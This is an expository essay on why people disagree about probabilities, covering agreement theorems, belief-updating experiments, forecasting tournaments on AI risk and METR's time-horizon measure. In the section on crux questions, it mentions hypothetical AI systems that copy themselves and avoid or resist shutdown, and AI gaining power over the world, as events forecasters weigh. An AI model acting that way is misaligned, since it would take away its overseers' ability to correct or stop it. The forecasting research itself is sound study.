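Lederman argues that even ideally rational people may not know by reflection alone which prior is correct, because the correct prior may depend on physical facts that nobody can discover that way. Even if reflection could reveal it, a rational person might be unsure of it, just as she might be unsure of an unproved mathematical conjecture. His examples show that Morris's argument needs further premises, though they don't show that people do share priors.

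Lederman also gives a case in which both people know the prior and one perceives the outcome inexactly. An eight-sided die determines which of several rectangles Clarisse sees from a distance, and if it lands on either of two particular sides, she also gets a card that narrows the choice to two sizes. She can't distinguish lengths that differ by less than 0.6 centimetres. Walter knows the arrangement but sees nothing. Five of the eight equally likely outcomes count as "extreme", so Walter gives an extreme outcome a probability of 5/8. Whatever Clarisse sees, exactly half of the outcomes she can't rule out are extreme, so she gives an extreme outcome a probability of 1/2.

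The averaging step fails here because there is overlap between the sets of outcomes that Clarisse can't rule out. A medium-sized rectangle looks like several others, so it belongs to several of these sets, and adding over them counts it more than once.

### Agreement without the usual common prior

Overlapping information doesn't always prevent agreement. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, prove a version of the agreement theorem that needs neither information partitions nor a common prior over all the states. In their model, a person has a probability distribution for each event she might learn, and that distribution gives the event probability 1. These distributions obey the chain rule for nested events.

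The events in the collection together cover every state. The collection also contains the union of any of its events and, if they overlap, their intersection. In a given state, the person's information is the smallest event in the collection that contains that state. Their information in one state can therefore be a proper subset of their information in another, which a partition doesn't allow.

The theorem has three further conditions:

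- Each person is certain of her own probabilities.
- If a person is certain of something given an event in her collection, the part of that event in which it is true also belongs to the collection.
- Bob and Carly have the same distribution given the smallest event that contains the true state and belongs to both of their collections.

If Bob's and Carly's posteriors for A are then common certainty (both are certain of them, certain that both are certain, and so on), the posteriors are equal. Yang and Brandenburger don't know whether the theorem still holds without the first condition.

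If A has probability q given each of two events and also given their overlap, the proof adds the contributions of the two events and subtracts that of the overlap, which would otherwise be counted twice. This shows that A has probability q given their union. The method works because the overlap is itself something the person might learn. Clarisse doesn't fit this framework, because when she sees a middling rectangle, her information is a larger set than the part the overlapping sets share.

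A storm that will hit one of four towns, a, b, c or d, can illustrate Yang and Brandenburger's example of agreement without a common prior. At first Carly is certain that it will hit a or b, and Bob is certain that it will hit c or d. The storm is in fact heading for a, and both learn that it will hit a or b. Bob had given this a probability of zero, but he had already specified that he would consider a and b equally likely if he learned it. Carly also considers them equally likely, so both give town a a probability of 1/2, although at first each was certain that the other was wrong.

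Conversely, a common prior is not enough to ensure agreement if people learn something they had ruled out. In another of their examples, Bob and Carly are both certain that the storm will hit d, but it will actually hit b or c. Carly learns this and becomes certain of b, while Bob learns only that it won't hit d and becomes certain of c. It is then common certainty that Carly gives b a probability of 1 and Bob gives it 0. This can happen because their common prior put no limits on what they could believe once d was ruled out.

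The example breaks the second condition, because Carly is certain of b given "b or c", but b alone is not in her collection. Yang and Brandenburger show how to enlarge the collections until they meet the condition. Both people can then learn b alone or c alone. If the storm hits b, both give b a probability of 1, and if it hits c, both give b a probability of 0, so they no longer have common certainty of different probabilities. The enlargement also puts "b or c" in both collections, which reveals a previously hidden difference, that given "b or c", Carly is certain of b and Bob is certain of c.

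For people who read the same public survey, the third condition of Yang and Brandenburger's theorem is as strong as its conclusion. "Deep snow" is the smallest event that contains the true state and belongs to both Bob's and Carly's collections, so the condition requires them to have the same probability of a flood given deep snow. Their probabilities are 0.80 and 0.33, so the condition fails. The theorem allows people to have very different priors elsewhere, but it provides no reason for them to interpret the survey the same way.

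## Experiments on exchanging information and using probability words

Two readers of a snow survey may lack a common prior, but researchers can give people one in a laboratory. They show everyone the same urns, explain how they will pick one, and let each person see some balls from it. Everyone can then work out what each colour implies about which urn was picked. If people still disagree after exchanging opinions, the cause is probably how they reason or how they think others reason.

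### Learning from other people's estimates

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, ran an experiment much like the conversations in the theory. Participants started with private information and acted on it, then repeatedly learned a summary of everyone's actions and acted again. Perfect Bayesians would extract information from the summaries until they had pooled everything they knew. The participants' behaviour roughly fitted this model, but they used the summaries less efficiently and pooled only part of their information.

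In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) looked more closely at what goes wrong. They divided 48 students into groups of six and picked one of four urns at random. Each urn had two compartments. In the table, "mostly" means three balls out of four.

| Urn | First compartment | Second compartment | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mostly green | mostly white | 1 |
| B | mostly red | mostly black | 1 |
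| C | mostly green | mostly black | 2 |
| D | mostly red | mostly white | 2 |

The students had to bet on the urn's class. Each saw one private draw from the first compartment, and then the whole group watched 14 public draws. The private draw is useless by itself, because each class has one mostly green urn and one mostly red one. But suppose the public draws show that the second compartment is mostly white, so the urn is A or D. A student who drew green should then give class 1 a probability of 3/4, and one who drew red, 1/4. The public draws have made their probabilities diverge, although they share a prior and agree about what the draws mean. The two kinds of draw are complements, like the two coins whose results might differ.

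In half of the game's 24 rounds, all the public draws came from the second compartment, and disagreement became more frequent as the draws went on. In the other half, the public draws came from both compartments, so they eventually outweighed the private draws, and disagreement became less frequent. Both trends match the Bayesian prediction.

Students bet after every draw. The rules made it best to place about ten times as many bets on a class as its probability, so a probability of 0.65 meant placing six bets. At the end of each game, students saw the total of everyone's bets so far and could bet once more. If all six were Bayesians and this was common knowledge, their final bets would agree, but in 9 of the 24 games they didn't.

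Most students followed the totals. Only 16 of the 144 final choices did not favour the class with more bets, which was the correct class in 21 games. But practice didn't help. The number of such choices rose from two in the students' first game to five in their second and nine in their third.

Each of a student's own earlier bets influenced her final choice more than twice as much as each bet by another student. Much of this difference came from the roughly one fifth of students who clearly favoured one class after seeing only their private draw, when both classes were equally likely. These students gave their own bets more than ten times as much weight as other people's. Students who had started correctly gave their own bets about 50% more weight than other people's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

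Andreoni and Mylovanov conclude that the students lacked common knowledge of rationality. Even a perfect Bayesian who suspected that the others were betting at random would have little reason to follow them, and would move only part of the way toward their view. The suspicion had some basis, because a fifth of the students did bet at random at first. The result is therefore consistent with the agreement theorem, but it shows how easily one of the theorem's premises can fail, even when the prior is known and the problem is very simple.

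### When people share the evidence itself

If people discount each other's opinions only because they distrust each other's reasoning, they should not discount each other's raw evidence. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, tested this with 500 people in Chennai, India. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, with every number from 4 to 16 equally likely. In one condition, a participant drew two sets of one, five or nine balls herself before guessing. In another, she drew one set and a partner drew the other, and the two could talk face to face before guessing privately. Partners split their earnings equally, so neither gained by hiding anything.

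After these conversations, people's guesses responded 54% less to their partner's draws than to their own. Suppose Bob has drawn three more red balls than white and Carly three more white than red. Together their draws balance, so both should guess 10. But if each knows all of the other's draws and gives them only 46% of the weight of their own, they will still disagree. Bob will guess as if they had drawn about 1.6 more red balls than white, and Carly will do the reverse.

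When the experimenter told participants exactly what their partner had drawn, they adjusted their guesses 87% less in response to those draws than to their own. The shortfall was smaller, at 46%, when a conversation followed, so the conversations did not cause it. In a second experiment, with 292 adults, some participants sat beside their partner and watched the balls come out of the urn. They still responded 41% less to their partner's draws than to their own, so distrust of the partner's report cannot be the main explanation.

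The effect was smaller, at 17%, among 4,489 online participants in Britain and the United States. These participants normally clicked a button to make their own draws. When the draws labelled as theirs appeared on the screen without a click, the effect fell to 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People seem to give more weight to evidence they acted to get. This may be why Andreoni and Mylovanov's students used the public draws well, since no student had made them.

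Most people were unaware of the bias. In the online experiment, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws alike, but their guesses responded 15% less to their partner's draws than to their own. Forecasters who are sure they have given a colleague's data full weight may be similarly mistaken.

*Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with married couples in India. When deciding individually, wives responded equally to their own information and their husband's. Husbands responded only half as much to their wife's information as to their own, even when it reached them intact. When couples decided jointly, they gave the two sources equal weight. Asking two people for a single answer may therefore pool their evidence better than letting them exchange it and then answer separately.

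People can disagree even when they have seen the same evidence. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2023), in *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning*, showed pairs of participants the same 30 draws from one of two urns. One urn held two orange balls and a purple one, and the other held the reverse. After each draw, participants stated their own probability for each urn and guessed their partner's. Two Bayesians would have stated the same probabilities after every draw, but these pairs did not, and more draws did not reliably bring their probabilities closer.

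Participants also underestimated how much they disagreed, tending to think that their partner was only slightly less sure than they were. People who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers gave more accurate probabilities, yet they expected less disagreement. Participants expected more disagreement when they learned that their partner had scored in the bottom half on this test, but a score in the top half made no difference. Two forecasters who have read the same report may therefore assume that they agree and never compare their probabilities.

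Such disagreements need not come from different priors, because people also misapply Bayes' rule to different degrees. Evdokimov and Garfagnini describe an earlier study by Oechssler and colleagues in which an urn held either seven red balls and three blue, or the reverse. Twelve draws produced eight red balls and four blue, so the correct probability that the urn was mostly red is 0.97. People who did well on the same kind of test gave 0.69 on average and people who did badly gave 0.59, so the two groups were much closer to each other than to the correct answer.

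### What readers take a word to mean

In all these experiments people worked with numbers or counts. Words add the risk that speaker and listener have different ranges of probability in mind. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

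An official scale can prevent such mistakes only if people use it. An American intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election printed a scale of fourteen probability terms, but its key judgments contained none of them, only levels of confidence. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". In principle, confidence describes how well founded a judgment is, and probability how likely it is to be true. One can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Friedman and colleagues think that analysts often mix the two up, so a reader can't tell whether the agencies disagreed about the probability or only about the strength of the evidence.

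Even when writers use an official scale, readers may not follow it. David Budescu and colleagues studied the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines each term by a numerical range. In samples from 24 countries, members of the public took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range beside the term brought their interpretations closer to the official ones and made them more alike across languages.

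### What rounding costs

Even a reader who knows the exact range of probabilities a word covers can't tell where in that range a forecast lies. Some foreign-policy analysts think this doesn't matter, because world politics is too complex for the difference between 60% and 70% to mean anything. Friedman and colleagues tested that view on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. The volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

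Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, moved each of the volunteers' percentage forecasts to the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much the squared error grew. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. They also tried seven equal bins and the seven unequal ones that American intelligence guidelines recommended in 2015. The table gives the average increase in error for all the volunteers and for three groups of them. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year.

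| | Seven official bins | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding because their errors were smaller and their forecasts had more detail to lose. Suppose that events a forecaster puts at 98% happen 98% of the time. Her mean squared error on them is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. With two bins, her 98% is rounded to 75%, which adds 0.23², or about 0.05, and more than triples the error. If events she puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, her error on them is 0.21, and rounding to 75% adds only 0.0025.

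The same arithmetic explains why the official bins do much better than the equal ones. Their categories are narrow at the ends of the scale, so 98% becomes 97% instead of 93%. The largest percentages also need careful reading, because they are increases on a very small base. For superforecasters with two bins, the median increase was 142%, far below the average of 562%.

Most forecasters would lose very little accuracy by using seven well-chosen words instead of numerical probabilities. But when Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of equal bins that caused no detectable loss on each question, 42% of questions needed more than seven. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven bins.

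Rounding did help in one exceptional case. When ordinary forecasters gave probabilities near 0 or 100%, moving them towards the middle slightly reduced the median error, which suggests that these forecasters were overconfident. After Friedman and colleagues controlled for overall accuracy, an hour of training in probability and working in a team both predicted the ability to make fine distinctions between probabilities, but education, numeracy and thinking style did not.

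These figures measure how accurate the rounded forecasts were, not how much a listener could learn from them. Bob and Carly's "likely", for example, was accurate, but neither of them learned anything from it. The bins also have fixed meanings, so the losses provide little evidence about words whose meaning changes during a conversation. Because everyone in the tournament answered in percentages, the study can't show whether people think differently when they have to answer in words.

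The forecasts were also short-term, made an average of 76 days before the question closed, though the results were similar for the shorter and longer horizons within the tournament. Nobody can yet run the same test on forecasts about events thirty years away, because it requires hundreds of questions whose answers are already known. A forecaster may be right to distinguish between 60% and 70% for such an event, but skill at questions that close within a few months is weak evidence that the distinction is justified.

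## Forecasting panels and structured exchanges about AI

Most forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability cannot be scored for years or decades, but researchers can still observe what forecasters do when they exchange reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute has run several such exchanges since 2022.

### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts in fields such as AI and biology. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion in teams. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

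Two questions concerned the arrival of advanced AI. The first was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The second was when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. Hadshar gives the median answers in a post written with the institute.

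| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median year for the four-part system | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

These samples are small. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, but only five AI experts answered the one about Bostrom and nine answered the one about the four-part system.

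Forecasters have little room to disagree about what the Bostrom question means, because one named person's judgment settles it, as Dana's belief did in Halpern and Kets's flood example. The gap between 20.5% and 45.5% for 2050 must therefore have another source.

Changing the definition of AGI made a bigger difference to the superforecasters' forecasts than switching to the experts' opinion. Their median year for the four-part system was 2060, but in a survey after the tournament they gave a median probability of 13% to AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation of the world.

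Some of the survey answers are also inconsistent with each other. The survey defined "transformative AI" as a scenario in which world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous record. The median superforecaster put the probability of this scenario by 2070 at 3.8%. On a separate question that asked directly about growth that large by 2100, the median was 3%. For AI experts, the two medians were 15% and 5%. An event can't be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one, so if the same people answered both questions, some of their answers can't have come from a single prior.

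*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. One team's summary of its debate over the four-part system suggests why. Members who forecast early dates were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who forecast late dates looked back over about 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Both records were public, so these forecasters disagreed about how much weight each deserved.

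The tournament came closer to pooling evidence than to establishing a common prior. Its results can't show whether the experts and superforecasters had different priors or distrusted each other's judgment, because either would have kept their forecasts from converging.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The AI questions among them covered scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and the year an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

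| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by less. For each of the four outcomes, the ratio between the columns favours the experts' view of AI by between 2 and 4 to 1. The outcomes are far from independent, and a single surge in the ability of language models could explain all four. In that case, the combined evidence is worth little more than one of these ratios. If the outcomes were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the ratios, giving odds of about 65 to 1.

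On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumes no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

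The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risks. Accuracy on these questions is therefore little help to a forecaster deciding which side to defer to.

### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

Some critics of the tournament thought that the two sides had not engaged enough with each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that gave 22 people eight weeks to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

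Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. All had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The organisers expected them to put the probability of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. In these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds.

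The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited what sounds like an argument from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

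In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that poor communication was not the main cause of the disagreement, though they allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

Of all the institute's exercises, this one came closest to making posteriors common knowledge. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* warns that obstacles to sharing data can also keep people's honest probabilities from becoming common knowledge, but participants here discussed each other's forecasts for weeks on a shared platform and in video calls. If they had also had a common prior and trusted each other's reasoning, their forecasts should have converged.

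The study can't fully separate different priors from distrust. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, but three of the eleven concerned participants were not, and some people thought the other side had its facts wrong. Conlon and colleagues knew what each ball was worth in the urn experiments, so they could measure how much people discounted a partner's evidence, but nobody knows the correct response to an argument about AI risk.

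The organisers also chose people who disagreed strongly, so the result may not apply to forecasters in general. Scientists who work with their opponents to test a disputed theory seem to change their minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of such scientists reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. But those scientists could run new studies, whereas the AI forecasters had to wait for events.

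### How to measure what a question is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for short-term questions, nearly all about events before 2030. They turned the most promising into 33 questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and four that took about an hour. For each question C, participants gave their probability of a "yes" and their probability of catastrophe, U, given a "yes". Their probability of U given a "no" follows from these figures and their overall probability of U.

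Rosenberg and colleagues call the amount by which a person expects the answer to change her forecast the *value of information*. Their published figures match this formula:

VOI = P(C) · D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) · D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new forecast q from the old forecast p:

D(q, p) = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more on a logarithmic scale than on an ordinary one, which matters because most of the sceptics' forecasts were very low.

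In one of the project's examples, a forecaster gives catastrophe a probability of 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance of a demonstration by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If this happens, her forecast will rise to 28%, and otherwise it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the value of this question is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the question provides about 2% of that maximum. This was relatively good by the project's standards. Each participant's own best question was worth more, with a median of about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

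A question has no value if neither answer would change the forecast. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data for the project, a sceptic with the alias Eve puts the probability of catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance of severe AI-assisted cyberattacks before 2030, but her forecast would stay at 3% if they happened.

A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. Their disagreement is measured by how much each would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's view if the other is right. On an ideal question, Bob and Carly would agree about what each answer means but not about which answer is likely. For instance, both might give catastrophe a probability of 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% otherwise, while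 Bob gives such growth a 1% chance and Carly gives it 44%. They would then almost agree once they knew whether the growth had happened.

### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

The questions the participants found were nothing like this ideal. The table gives median forecasts for five of them. Each median may come from a different person, so a row doesn't describe any one forecaster.

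| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
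| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages over 4% from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question in the first row did the most to bring the two sides together. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning its answer would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The reduction is small because the two groups' medians would still be more than 20 points apart after either answer, even though the groups disagree sharply about whether evaluators will find such abilities.

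The sceptics couldn't have expected to move far, because a Bayesian's possible later forecasts must average to her current one. A sceptic at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to later being at 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Most of any expected convergence therefore has to come from the concerned forecasters lowering their estimates.

Two forecasters can also expect different amounts of convergence from the same test. Suppose Carly gives catastrophe a probability of 25% and a worrying test result a probability of 20%. A worrying result would raise her forecast to 40%, and its absence would lower it to 21.25%. Bob gives catastrophe 0.1% and a worrying result 1%, and that result would raise his forecast to 1%. The gap between their forecasts, now 24.9 percentage points, would grow to 39 with a worrying result and shrink to about 21.2 without one. Bob expects the gap to narrow by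 about 3.6 points because he is almost sure the result won't be worrying. Carly expects it to narrow by only about 0.2 points because, by her probabilities, the possible increase nearly cancels out the likely decrease.

Some events would change forecasts a lot but are too unlikely to make very useful questions. If AI caused two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the sceptics gave such incidents a 0.25% chance. The concerned group's answers varied more with the version of the question. Their median estimate without the incidents was 23% in both versions, but with the incidents it was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the longer one. The group had eleven people, so this reversal may mean little, but some of them may also have expected the incidents to prompt a strong response.

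People seemed to treat a change of mind in their own camp as especially informative. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would be 50 times as high if superforecasters changed their minds as if they didn't. A change of mind among alignment researchers would make no difference to the median sceptic, but it would lower the concerned group's median estimate to 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably infer from such a change that someone they trust had seen surprising new information. Aumann's Bayesians treat everyone's opinions this way, but these forecasters did so selectively.

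The participants may also have had different events in mind when they answered the same question. If they learned only that an AI had "resisted being shut down", someone who expects dangerous AI might picture a system holding out against governments, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that technically met the criteria. A reader of a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI could avoid shutdown just by keeping copies of itself with several cloud providers, or would have to break into secure computing centres.

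Participants considered the questions one at a time and weren't asked for forecasts that depended on more than one event. Several surprising answers together might close much more of the gap than any one of them.

### Agreement about 2100 and disagreement about dates

The same participants also answered some questions about timing, and the gap between the groups depended on the question. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics' median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

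The main disagreement is partly over how long very capable AI would take to gain power over the world, rather than whether it will exist this century. Some sceptics argued that gaining such power would also require strong physical abilities. The two groups' forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were quite close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly.

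Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to views that people held before they considered AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals when humans reached their continents. The two groups also disagreed about how much to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. These starting points act as different priors, and the different standards for arguments lead people to interpret the same evidence differently.

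### The expert panel of 2026

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month, but doesn't ask them to persuade each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each account for roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts. The two would contribute equally if, for example, every expert's forecast of a date had a standard deviation of ten years and the experts' central dates also had a standard deviation of ten years. Because panellists don't exchange evidence, the survey can't show how much of their disagreement comes from private information and how much from different readings of the same facts.

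The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. The survey's definition of AGI required that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

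The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the chance that the panel does not agree this century. An expert with these median forecasts would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% by 2065, so she would reach even odds between 2050 and 2065.

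In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', and now it is three years earlier. But the participants, the definition of advanced AI and the form of the question have all changed, so this doesn't show that the superforecasters have become more optimistic about AI progress than the experts.

A better comparison comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in 2026. They rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months without any organised debate. New developments may have narrowed the gap more than the arguments of 2022 and 2023 did, though it was small to begin with.

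The panel also forecast AI time horizons, measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a given success rate, here 80%. When the survey began, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the longest time horizon had risen by 1.6 of the 1.9 hours that the median expert expected it to gain by the end of the year.

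One such result doesn't show that the panel's longer-term forecasts are wrong too. Similar short-term forecasts can go with very different long-term ones. The superforecasters' and the public's forecasts of the time horizon at the end of 2026 differed by only half an hour, but their median dates for a time horizon of eight hours were 2028 and 2037, respectively. The public's figures imply that the time horizon will take more than ten years to grow from three hours to eight. The forecasts for 2026 alone would not have shown most of this disagreement.

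The next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, separated the pace of AI progress from its consequences. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), respondents estimated the probability that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

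Two experts who agree about the danger in each scenario can therefore still give very different overall forecasts. An expert who gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance and the slow one 90% would put the overall risk at 2.8%, while one with the opposite weights would put it at 9.2%. Besides disagreeing about pace, the panellists disagreed about what would happen within a given scenario. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything on that scale could happen, and others did not.

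## Measured AI trends and the dates drawn from them

METR publishes the time horizons that the panel was asked to forecast, along with its method and data, so people who draw different dates from them are mostly using the same evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and investors have searched METR's chart for signs that progress is slowing or speeding up, and for confirmation of what they already believed. The chart is compatible with all of these readings because the estimates for the best models have very wide intervals.

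### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

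log(p / (1 − p)) = β · log(h / t)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a human t hours, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8. For the early Mythos model, it was about 3.1 hours, while the 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours. If the 50% time horizon were exactly 16 hours, the curve would put the 99% time horizon at about four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% time horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the results.

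The hours in a 16-hour time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people who set the times were new to each project, so METR compares a task's length to the time a new hire or freelancer would need. It warns that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon could not do every job, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score.

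Human completion times are especially uncertain for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

### The readings of 2026

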